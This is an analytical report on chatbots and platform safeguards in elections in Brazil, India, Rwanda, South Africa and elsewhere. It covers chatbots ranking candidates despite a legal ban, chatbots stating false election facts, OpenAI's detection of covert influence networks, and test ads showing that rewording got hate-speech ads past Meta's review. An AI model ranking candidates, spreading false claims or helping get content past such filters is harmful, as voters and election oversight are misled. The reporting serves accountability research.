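Brazil went further than any developer by making some restrictions on chatbot answers legally binding. In March 2026 its electoral court banned providers of AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates and parties, even when users ask. The court also banned them from giving opinions or directly or indirectly favouring a candidate. It set no specific penalty. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told the news agency AFP that the court could order daily fines, but that companies could challenge the amounts.

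AFP tested the rule a few weeks later by asking chatbots for the best candidates, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them (The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box*, 2026). One of ChatGPT's two "technically" best options was Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running. President Lula ranked between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. OpenAI replied that it trained ChatGPT not to favour candidates.

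ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, has tracked seven chatbots since just before the ban. For the May round of its *Boca de IA* (2026), researchers opened a new free account with each service and asked 12 questions, each in a fresh conversation. They asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate on crime or health, who would make the best governor in each of five states, and whether Brazil's voting machines were reliable. The table shows the share of answers that ranked candidates. The July figures come from Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026).

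| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The increase between March and May is weak evidence that the ban backfired, because Meta AI accounts for all of it. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. The scores also rest on very few answers. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, so a single answer would change a score by nine points. The July scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because that round covered governors in all 27 states, and answers about governors ranked candidates more often (93 percent) than answers about the presidency (81 percent).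 The figures do support the conclusion that four months after the ban, no chatbot was close to obeying it as ITS Rio reads it.

In July, ITS Rio used a strict definition of ranking, which covered any answer that presented a favourite, highlighted one candidate over the others, or mentioned only a few without explaining the choice. By this definition, 100 percent of Claude's answers were rankings, although Claude began by declining to give an opinion every time someone asked it for the best candidate. It then offered a "neutral" overview that put the main candidates in an order.

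It is unclear whether such an answer breaks the law, because there is no settled case law. The electoral court's disinformation unit was much less critical than ITS Rio. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) reports that on 2 September the unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to recommend candidates. Both judgements could describe the same answers, because the unit may have looked for a recommendation, while ITS Rio looked for any ordering of candidates.

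Researchers at FGV, a Brazilian university, found that chatbots did not tell people how to vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7 percent of the answers that mentioned both (reported in Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). This does not necessarily show a bias toward Lula. A journalist might also list him first because he is the sitting president and led many polls. Alphabetical order cannot explain the pattern, because it would put Flávio Bolsonaro first by either first name or surname.

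ITS Rio found clearer harm to minor candidates. Few of the chatbots mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, who were low in the polls. A complete list of candidates in alphabetical order would meet most of the institute's objections, though it would do little to help voters choose.

### Advice that follows the voter's profile

Chatbots gave more direct advice when given information about the user. Between 24 June and 1 July, Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI under three invented profiles: a right-wing voter, a progressive and a voter with no stated preferences. Grok told the right-wing voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro and said that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with that profile. It told the progressive to vote for Lula. *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial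 in the newspaper Diário da Região, described this as unsurprising and false statements as the greater concern.

That view has some merit. A voter who describes her politics and asks which candidate fits them wants much the same help that an online voting guide gives, and Grok's two answers were not obviously wrong. But the court's rule explicitly forbids such answers, and they undercut the court unit's praise. A test that asks only a bare question from a new account will miss this behaviour. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported on a larger analysis of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations, which also found chatbots suggesting candidates.

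Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters were likely to see chatbots as neutral and so read their answers less critically. Some politicians encourage this trust. In April, Flávio Bolsonaro urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is".

### Wrong answers about the election

Ekō also checked the answers against election law, court decisions and news reports. Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that 24 percent of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12 percent each for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 percent for Gemini. With 25 questions, the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is only one question, but Meta AI's result stands out. One of its mistakes was to deny flatly that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or jailed over the coup attempt.

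Meta AI, the assistant with the most errors, also has one of the largest audiences. In a survey of Brazilian internet users aged 16 or over, Cetic.br's *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada* found that 42 percent had used it inside WhatsApp, compared with 47 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Gemini. They may not have used it for politics, but it was already in the app where many of them talk to their families.

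In March, three months before Ekō's test, ITS Rio found that Meta AI systematically blocked election questions, so it would have given hardly any wrong answers about the election then. By May it answered them all, with sections on how to choose a candidate and on what people were posting on Instagram and Facebook. Meta had moved the assistant from its Llama models to a new line called Muse in early April, and ITS Rio suggests that this may explain the change. If so, a model update removed the safeguard about a month after the court had tightened the rules. In India, Meta AI became generally available only as the 2024 election ended, and how it handles questions about the next national election will depend on the design Meta is using by then.

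ITS Rio found a much lower error rate, at 4 percent of answers in both March and May. It asked fewer factual questions than Ekō and counted only identifiable errors, such as a wrong party or an invented candidate. The worst cases came in March, when Perplexity said there would be no presidential election in 2026 and DeepSeek listed a social organisation as a candidate. Most of the errors in May were old party memberships presented as current. The count left out some odd answers, such as Claude telling a user that the October 2026 election was not "this year" while acknowledging that it was 2026.

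Web search also created problems. References to official sources rose from 12 percent of answers in March to about 30 percent in May, but when a user asked who the best candidate was, Perplexity cited Polymarket, a foreign betting site, as evidence of who was ahead. Brazil had banned trading in election bets the month before, and betting prices don't show which candidate is best.

In July, the chatbots made more mistakes about candidates for governor than about presidential candidates, with the most in states in Brazil's North and Northeast. These regions are poorer, and their local races probably get less coverage for a model to learn from or find. The same is likely true of races for a provincial seat in Pakistan or a state assembly in India.

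Trust in voting machines is a sensitive subject in Brazil, where the electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false claims about the voting system. In September, the research centre InternetLab found that chatbots had reinforced distrust of that system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). The Brazilian Report described a similar pattern in a test of eight chatbots, which got most election facts right but still cast doubt on the machines. A chatbot could create doubt without making a false statement, by giving a debunked claim and the official reply equal space.

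### Tests in other languages

Tests in Brazil are the best public evidence on how chatbots answer voters outside Western democracies. They mostly cover Portuguese, a language with plenty of training data. Even so, DeepSeek once replied in English to a question about the governor of Bahia.

In 2026, ISD put 2,400 prompts about American elections to six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and compared their answers in Spanish and English. For each state, it asked 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five that raised past controversies or disputed claims. The results may not apply to elections in Spanish-speaking countries, because the models have far more English material about American elections than Spanish material about, for example, a vote in Oaxaca.

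None of the tests described here put questions to chatbots in Hindi, Urdu, Indonesian or Zulu. ITS Rio's 12 questions would be easy to translate, but checking the answers would take more work because someone who knows the local candidates and rules has to read every one. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* explains that the institute now also collects chatbots' answers every day through their APIs and lets outside researchers request the archive. These records can show when a safeguard disappears, although an API may not give the same answer as the app on a voter's phone.

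## Finding and banning covert influence networks

A comment praising a president looks harmless to a content filter, whether a real supporter wrote it or a hidden operator had ChatGPT write thousands of versions for fake accounts. To catch the operator, a developer has to compare many requests and accounts and work out who is behind them. OpenAI published its first set of such cases in May 2024, while India was voting. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* described this as the first major move by an AI company, rather than a social media platform, to police the use of its tools for disinformation.

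### From a lead to a ban

Leads for investigations often come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) traces seven of its 11 case studies to a tip, press coverage or another organisation's research, and the other four to OpenAI's own investigators. The case studies include hackers and spammers as well as influence operations.

A lead may point to infrastructure, meaning the servers and connections an operator uses. In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that a suspected Chinese hacking group was emailing malware to the company's employees. Investigators studied the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that also used it.

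Investigators also look for repetition. Operators in Rwanda asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments with the same few hashtags. A short text can make one point in only a limited number of ways, so comments resemble one another more as the batch grows. A single request is often ambiguous, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges.

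Investigators next search public posts for text that the model produced. A match ties a social media account to the operation. They identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook this way in a case that OpenAI called A2Z because so many of the comments praised Azerbaijan. Investigators can also check whether a picture came from OpenAI's image model. OpenAI said that its AI tools had cut some of these steps from days to minutes, although people still had to judge the evidence. Its investigators have since described using AI agents to look for suspicious patterns.

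Once OpenAI bans the accounts, it may share what it has learned with other companies. In August 2024, for example, Microsoft exposed a group of websites that it called Storm-2035, run by an Iranian operation, and OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to locate the operators' ChatGPT accounts. The operators had also used those accounts to write posts for X and Instagram, which nobody had connected to the websites. After OpenAI shared this, Meta linked the Instagram account to an older Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland.

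The A2Z case is the best evidence of what a ban achieves. OpenAI cut off the operators in early June 2024, and the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive through the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Some started again in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models. The ban therefore kept the accounts inactive for almost three months, before the operators found another supplier or went back to writing posts themselves.

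### What the developer can see

Operators mostly use ChatGPT after they have email addresses and social media accounts but before their posts reach an audience. OpenAI can read their requests and ChatGPT's replies, including drafts they never publish, but it can't see who reads the finished posts. Platform companies such as Meta can examine a fake account's followers and activity, but they can't look up which company's model wrote its comments.

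OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) acknowledges that the company does not always know how people distribute its products' output. In one case, a gambling-spam network used the models to write direct messages. Investigators could not confirm that anyone received them, and they would have the same trouble with WhatsApp messages.

To estimate an operation's reach, OpenAI counts likes, replies and shares on the public posts it can find, looks for press coverage, and rates the operation on the Breakout Scale, which does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

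| Category | What qualifies | Cases rated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One | Posts on one platform, with no sign of spreading | Comments attacking the foundation of the late Russian dissident Alexei Navalny |
| Two | Some spread on one platform, or posts on several platforms that don't reach real communities | Zero Zeno (India) and the Rwandan network |
| Three | Posts on several platforms, with real people in different settings responding | Russian-run news sites that formed partnerships with a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church |
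| Four | Established media carry the material | Iranian articles under false names, 2026 |
| Five | A prominent figure responds in public | A Russian operation in Latin America, 2026 |
| Six | A policy change, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

OpenAI put all four election-related networks it disrupted between January and October 2024 in Category Two. The Iranian operation was at the bottom of the category because its posts appeared on several platforms but real people hardly noticed them. A2Z was at the top because some people replied to its posts, even if only to argue.

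### Zero Zeno and the Indian election

STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel, ran a network on X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and its own websites. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the firm's accounts produced material criticising Hamas and Qatar and supporting Israel. OpenAI included "zero" in the operation's name because of its low engagement.

In May 2024 the network started generating comments on India's election. GZERO Media reported that the comments criticised the ruling BJP and praised Congress. OpenAI said it stopped this activity less than 24 hours after it began.

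That is very fast, especially because OpenAI counted from the start of the activity rather than from a complaint. But the figure applies only to the comments about India. STOIC was already using the models for other subjects. If OpenAI's investigators were already watching its accounts for that reason, they might have taken longer to stop a network they had never seen before.

On 29 May, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Meta reported removing six influence campaigns from its platforms, including STOIC's. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta had found AI-generated text, images and video in several recent operations but said this had not made them harder to disrupt. OpenAI's ban took away a writing tool, while Meta's removals took away the accounts that published the results on Facebook and Instagram.

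The BJP complained that OpenAI should have told the public as soon as it detected the threat in May, according to Business Standard's *BJP slams OpenAI for late report on dangerous threat*. OpenAI published its report on 30 May, two days before the last phase of voting, and the exact date of detection remains unknown. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister who had accused Gemini of breaking the law in February, said Indian political parties or people acting for them were behind the interference. OpenAI named STOIC in its statement but did not name a client.

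The BJP had a fair point about the date, which OpenAI could have published without harming its investigation. An immediate announcement would have been harder to justify, because the comments had attracted little attention and a public warning in the middle of the election would have drawn far more to them. It would also have let the BJP allege foreign interference before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible.

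### Rwanda's pro-government network

The Rwandan network was the only one of OpenAI's four that dealt exclusively with an election, the vote of 15 July 2024. That June, the Clemson University paper *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) exposed the network, which used AI to promote President Paul Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, on X.

The Clemson team had been studying reactions to "Rwanda Classified", a journalistic investigation into the government's treatment of its critics. At least 464 accounts had flooded online discussion of the investigation with messages supporting Kagame. A member of the team wrote in Polity's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024) that the network had produced more than 650,000 messages since January.

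OpenAI followed this lead and banned a number of ChatGPT accounts in early July, at most about two weeks before the vote. According to OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), the operators generated comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda about what the party had done for the country. Some accounts on X posted hundreds of tweets an hour, and sometimes several accounts posted the same tweet. After the ban, the operators opened new ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI also banned.

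OpenAI's investigators found at least thousands of tweets, compared with Clemson's 650,000 messages. The two figures are compatible because Clemson counted everything the network posted, while OpenAI could trace only what its own models had written. A developer may therefore be able to document only a small part of an operation. Africa Confidential reported that the network also used AI tools other than ChatGPT, and that X was not known to have taken action against the accounts at the time.

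The tweets OpenAI found each had fewer than ten likes, replies or shares, and many had none. But some of the network's hashtags reached X's top ten trends in Rwanda. The party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, was also using one of them, so OpenAI could not tell how much the fake accounts had contributed. It called the operation "potentially" Category Two.

The rating may also overlook the network's purpose. An operator who floods a discussion of a murdered or silenced critic can succeed without anyone liking the messages if they make the original reporting harder to find, and likes and shares would not measure that. The election result was in little doubt anyway, since Africa Confidential already expected another landslide for Kagame.

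At least one of the accounts that Clemson identified stayed active long after the election. Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* describes a later post from the account calling for South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, to resign. Three of the four images in the post came from Grok, the AI built into X. OpenAI could do nothing about those images, and the same company owned both Grok and X, where the post appeared.

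### Whether the impact was limited

OpenAI concluded that no election-related operation it had observed in 2024 had gone viral or built a lasting audience through its models. This conclusion is carefully worded and fits the cases OpenAI published, but it is much weaker evidence about influence operations in general.

One reason is how the cases were selected. OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations by October 2024 and described its case studies as a sample, but readers can't check how it chose them. It could also investigate only operations it had noticed. OpenAI is less likely to get a tip about a network in a country where no university or newspaper studies fake accounts, and it learned of the Rwandan network through researchers in South Carolina.

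The operations OpenAI finds are not necessarily less harmful than those it misses, though. An operation with a large audience attracts attention from journalists and rival campaigns, so OpenAI is more likely to hear about it than about one with twenty followers. Operations that spread through private messages or look like ordinary local support are the most likely to escape detection.

OpenAI also grades its own cases. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale before he joined the company, co-wrote its October 2024 report. No one outside the company has the account data to repeat his assessment. In June 2026, when OpenAI reported on foreign campaigns against American data centres, CyberScoop pointed out another conflict of interest, since the company was raising money to build such centres. The same article called engagement by outsiders an "imperfect but important" indicator of impact.

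AI may also have helped operators whose campaigns reached few people. OpenAI estimated that an operation on the scale of A2Z would probably once have needed a large team, with higher costs and a greater risk of leaks. AI may have let a few operators do the same unsuccessful work more cheaply, which would allow them to make more attempts.

The Rwandan and A2Z accounts raise the most serious doubt about bans, since both carried on with material that did not come from OpenAI. A developer can establish that its own ban worked, but it cannot see what the same people do with a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model.

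### The countries missing from the reports

Of the five countries, only India appears in the October 2024 report as the subject of an influence operation. The report mentions Pakistan because Iranian hackers used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity staff into Persian. It does not mention Indonesia, Mexico or South Africa.

Timing partly explains this. The detailed case studies cover bans from June to September, and OpenAI's May statement covered the previous three months, but Pakistan and Indonesia had voted in February. However, the count of four election-related networks goes back to the beginning of the year, so it should include any that OpenAI caught before those votes. Either no such networks used its models or OpenAI did not find them, and its reports do not show which.

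No threat report covered Pemilu.AI, the Indonesian campaign app, which worked openly and so was not a covert operation. The app's technical route to the model was no obstacle, because OpenAI can evidently trace activity through another company's product when it suspects deception. It found A2Z through its API and traced the gambling-spam network to accounts that reached its models through an Israeli start-up.

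Anthropic's topic-sorting tool, Clio, could help staff find networks without a tip by showing them unusual clusters of conversations. But its first use on elections, for the American vote in November 2024, came too late for the five countries. Anthropic found that users asked for explanation or analysis in about two thirds of election conversations that week, and that a small proportion of the conversations broke its rules. The published chart covers American users of the free and Pro versions of Claude, so it leaves out companies that use the model through the API.

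Anthropic considered the risk of election misuse fairly low because Claude produced only text, in conversations with one user at a time. But the Rwandan network needed only text, since its operators could copy the comments to X themselves.

### The Philippines

OpenAI's later reports include two clusters of accounts that posted about the territorial dispute and president of the Philippines, but not about an election. In *Nine—emdash line*, a case from October 2025, the accounts posted about China's claims to most of the South China Sea, which the Philippines and Vietnam reject. The operators also asked for lists of less regulated forums in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

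OpenAI's 2026 case *Tech and Tariffs* included a cartoon of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. An account from the earlier operation had shared a video on the same theme. OpenAI rated the newer cluster Category One, and most of its posts got little or no engagement. The operators had also spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, so OpenAI was assessing an operation that had targeted the company itself.

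### Dark Clark

The run of low ratings ended on 8 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* rated a Russian operation targeting Latin America Category Five. OpenAI had banned the group of accounts behind it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. Most of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

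OpenAI called the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. Local people it recruited wrote most of what it published, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

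Several of the operation's falsehoods drew a public response. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the main ones:

- In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. A fact-checker also examined a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.
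- In Bolivia, during protests in May 2026, a fake recording of a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

The rating was based on a case in Peru. The operators wrote in an internal report that they had posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a wartime nationalist, because his movement killed Polish civilians. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

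AI played a modest part in the operation. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but NPR reported that fakes were a minority of the workload. Anyone could have written the email to the Peruvian schools without AI. OpenAI said the operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Category Five rating describes how far the operation spread, and ChatGPT may have contributed little to that.

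The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually full view because they described what had happened after publication. But the operators were also boasting to a boss, and Bot Mutiny notes that they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI compared their claims with press coverage and official statements. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who had exposed the Rwandan network, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as "a shortcut" and that it had helped to get them caught.

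The ban came late compared with the one in India. The Ecuadorian fact-check dates from March and the recordings in Bolivia from May, while OpenAI announced the ban in October. It may have closed the accounts earlier, but by then the stories had already spread.

Linvill thought AI had mattered more in an Iranian operation OpenAI disclosed on the same day. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and pitch them to editors under seven false names. They placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. A few years earlier, Linvill said, an Iranian group would have struggled to write English convincing enough to publish. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four but the same operators' social media comments only Category Two. In 2024, OpenAI had based its judgement of limited impact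 mainly on social media posts like those comments.

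## Advertising review in India, South Africa and Mexico

An advertiser has to submit its message to the platform for approval, whereas people who run a covert network try to hide it from the platform. The platform can therefore stop a false or hateful advertisement before any voter sees it. It also earns money from the advertisements it approves, so it has less excuse for missing a bad one than for missing a fake comment among millions of real ones.

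### How a platform checks an advertisement

Before running an advertisement that Meta treats as political, the account holder must confirm their identity and add a disclaimer naming whoever is paying. Other advertisements skip this authorisation, so someone in Hyderabad could pay Facebook to show voters an AI-made picture of a burning voting machine without going through these checks if Meta did not treat the advertisement as political. Google also verifies advertisers, and its *Informe de Seguridad de los Anuncios* (2026) describes this as a way to keep out malicious advertisers and show people who is behind the advertisements they see.

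Classifiers then scan the advertisement, much as content filters scan requests to an AI model, and a human may review it afterwards. A Meta spokesperson told Storyboard18, an Indian news site, that the company reviews advertisements before and after they go live. The platform can still take down an approved advertisement and suspend the advertiser if a later review or a complaint reveals a violation.

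Meta's disclosure rule for AI applies worldwide to advertisements about politics or social issues that contain a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio. Advertisers must disclose that they created or altered the material digitally if it shows:

- a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do
- a realistic-looking person who does not exist, or a realistic event that did not happen
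- a real event, but with altered footage or a recording that is not genuine

The rule would require a disclosure on the picture of the burning machine but not on the cuddly cartoon of Prabowo in Indonesia, which nobody could take for a photograph. It relies on advertisers to declare their own fakes, and it applies only if someone has recognised the advertisement as political. In November 2023, according to Storyboard18, Meta also barred political campaigns from using its generative AI advertising tools, but campaigns could still make their pictures with other tools.

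Outsiders can test advertising review more easily than any other platform safeguard. To test how Facebook handles ordinary posts, researchers would have to publish hate speech and see whether anyone removed it. But advertisers get a decision before publication, so researchers can submit advertisements that clearly break the rules, schedule them for a later date, record which ones the platform approves, and delete them before they run. This lets them measure the share that the platform blocks without exposing users to the material. The method tests only the review before publication, so a platform can always answer that it would have caught the advertisement later.

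### The test during India's election

Ekō, the campaign group that tested chatbots in Brazil in 2026, tested Meta's advertising review with India Civil Watch International while India was voting. The researchers set up new Facebook accounts outside India and submitted 22 advertisements in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. They based the texts on hate speech and disinformation already common in India, and illustrated each with an image from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL·E. Between 8 and 13 May 2024, Meta approved 14 of the 22 within 24 hours, according to Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024). The researchers deleted all the advertisements before they were published.

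Ekō's full report, *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads*, describes the ads Meta approved. Some called for people to burn Muslims. One demanded the execution of a prominent opposition politician for supposed loyalty to Pakistan. Two alleged that voting machines were being destroyed and called for a violent uprising. Another targeted the ruling BJP and repeated the message of a doctored video in which the home minister, Amit Shah, seemed to threaten affirmative action for oppressed castes. The authorities had already arrested opposition party officials over that video.

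Meta rejected five advertisements for hate speech or incitement to violence, and another three because they might be political and so require authorisation. The researchers' dummy accounts could not get authorisation, so the 14 approved advertisements, including the one calling for a politician's execution, must have gone through as ordinary ones. Meta's disclosure rule was therefore never triggered. An advertiser could leave an AI image undeclared without lying about it, as long as Meta failed to notice that the advertisement was political.

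The researchers easily got around some of the rejections. After Meta flagged an advertisement that urged people to burn Muslim places of worship, they changed a few words or generated a different image within minutes, and Meta approved the revised versions in less than 12 hours.

The researchers also aimed the advertisements at districts entering the "silence period", which runs from 48 hours before polling until voting ends. India's Election Commission bans election advertising then, but Meta's systems let the researchers schedule it. Meta told Ekō that political advertisers were responsible for obeying the law, and that it took down advertisements the Commission flagged through a special channel. This leaves the Commission only about two days to find violations and have them removed, because it can't flag an advertisement until it is running.

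### Meta's reply

Meta replied to Ekō by asking for details of any content that might break its rules, and promised to act on them. It said that it removed violating advertisements regardless of how they were made, that its fact-checkers could rate AI content, and that it had signed the Munich accord. Meta told Storyboard18 that it could not comment on the findings because the researchers had "immediately deleted the ads in question".

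Meta has a point about the later reviews, because an advertisement that calls for killings might attract complaints within an hour of going live, and the test did not measure how long Meta would have left it up. But in that hour the advertisement can reach many people and do harm. The deletion is a weaker reason for not commenting. A few months earlier, Meta said that test advertisements in South Africa broke its rules, although those researchers had also deleted them before publication.

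Real advertisers also appeared to be getting hateful material through review. Ekō, India Civil Watch International and The London Story had found about two dozen "shadow advertisers" promoting memes, cartoons and short videos that dehumanised minorities and opposition parties. These advertisers had spent $1 million in the first three months of 2024, and Storyboard18 put their share at more than 22 percent of all political advertisements. According to Ekō, networks aligned with the BJP used loopholes to avoid the restrictions on disclaimers. The authorisation requirement might therefore not have stopped an organised group from running the three advertisements that Meta rejected as possibly political.

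### What 14 approvals out of 22 can show

Meta approved 64 percent of the advertisements, but 22 is a small number. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of approval rates that fit the result:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Meta approved 14 of the 22 advertisements, or 64 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for its approval rate on advertisements like these runs from about 43 to 80 percent.

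Even the lower figure is poor for texts that call for killing people. If Meta had been stopping 90 percent of such advertisements, the chance of at least 14 approvals in 22 decisions would have been less than one in 100 million. This calculation assumes the decisions were independent. They may not have been, because Ekō does not say whether some of the advertisements were reworded versions of rejected ones.

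The block rate also depends on what counts as a success. Meta blocked eight of the 22 ads, or 36 percent, but it recognised hate or incitement in only five, or 23 percent (range 10 to 43 percent, calculated in the same way). The lower rate better measures how well Meta detected the violations.

Ekō wrote the advertisements itself, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that. It also gave no results by language, though with only about four advertisements in each language, such results would have meant little.

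Ekō's test is weak evidence for its further conclusion that Meta could not detect AI images. The researchers submitted no matching advertisements with ordinary photographs, so it is unclear whether the AI images affected approval. Meta did not ban AI images in advertisements, and a reviewer could tell from the text alone that these advertisements broke the rules. None of them ran, so the test also cannot show whether Meta would have added an AI label for viewers.

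The images do provide some evidence about the developers' filters, since the researchers easily generated a person burning a voting machine, crowds of migrants at India's border, and Hindu and Muslim places of worship on fire. Image tools had also done badly at blocking such scenes in tests for the American election.

### Hate speech advertisements in South Africa

In late 2023, about six months before South Africa voted, the campaign group Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public interest law firm, tested advertising review on four platforms. Their ten advertisements contained hate speech against women journalists, based on real abuse that journalists had received, and video footage that also broke the platforms' rules. The texts compared women to vermin and called for people to beat and kill them. Global Witness said none of the texts was coded or difficult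 to interpret. The test did not require the platforms to detect AI fakes.

The researchers submitted each of the ten advertisements in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, so each platform made 40 decisions. The table shows how many advertisements each platform approved in each language.

| Language | Facebook | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Afrikaans | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
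| Xhosa | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zulu | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |

The platforms approved 158 of the 160 submissions. YouTube gave 21 of its 40 a "limited" status, which meant it still considered them suitable for some audiences. X halted the two English advertisements only after the researchers ran further tests of its approval process. Meta and TikTok approved everything within 24 hours.

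These results don't fit the common explanation that platforms mainly neglect languages other than English. Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, do give evidence of such neglect, citing leaked documents that show 87 percent of Facebook's spending on classifying misinformation went to English, the native language of only 9 percent of its users. But in South Africa, Facebook blocked nothing in either English or Zulu, so its spending on English did not protect South Africans who read it.

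TikTok's explanation makes language an even less likely cause. The company said that its software had correctly flagged the advertisements but that a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. It also said that its moderators spoke all four languages. The moderators may have had too little time or poor instructions, but TikTok did not say why the error was made.

Meta said that the advertisements violated its policies, that "both machines and people make mistakes", and that it could review an advertisement again once it was live. Google and X did not respond.

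The sample is effectively smaller than 160 decisions, because the researchers translated the same ten texts. A platform that caught one such text in four would miss all ten about 6 percent of the time. Even so, three platforms approved every text in every language. Global Witness and the law firm had also recently found that Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved advertisements with violent hate speech against foreigners in South Africa.

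Meta approved every advertisement in the South African test and 64 percent in the Indian one, but this does not prove it protected Indians better. The texts were different, and Meta rejected three of the Indian advertisements only because they looked political. By the time of the Indian test, Meta had also had half a year to improve its review, and India was in the middle of an election that Meta had publicly prepared for. The South African test took place before the campaign, so it cannot show how the same platforms reviewed advertisements in May 2024.

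A platform that lets through open calls for murder would probably have trouble detecting a subtler fake of a politician, such as one with a polite script and a plausible voice. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have submitted political deepfakes as test advertisements in South Africa before the vote.

### Claudia Sheinbaum's face in an investment scam

Mexico had no comparable test, but fakes did circulate there. In November 2023, Senator Alejandra Lagunes said she was very worried that deepfakes could distort reality and affect democracy, Mexico News Daily reported. Two months later, the fake that attracted the most attention was a scam.

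In January 2024, a scam video used the face and a copy of the voice of Claudia Sheinbaum, the presidential candidate of Mexico's governing party, Morena, to advertise large returns on an investment of 4,000 pesos. It circulated widely on social media and messaging apps, according to OECD's *Claudia Sheinbaum warns of AI deepfake video used in investment scam*. In ABC Noticias' *Alerta Claudia Sheinbaum por video fraudulento* (2024), she said that a video in which she seemed to sell shares in Pemex, the state oil company, had been spreading for several months. Other accounts mention an invented financial platform, so there was probably more than one version.

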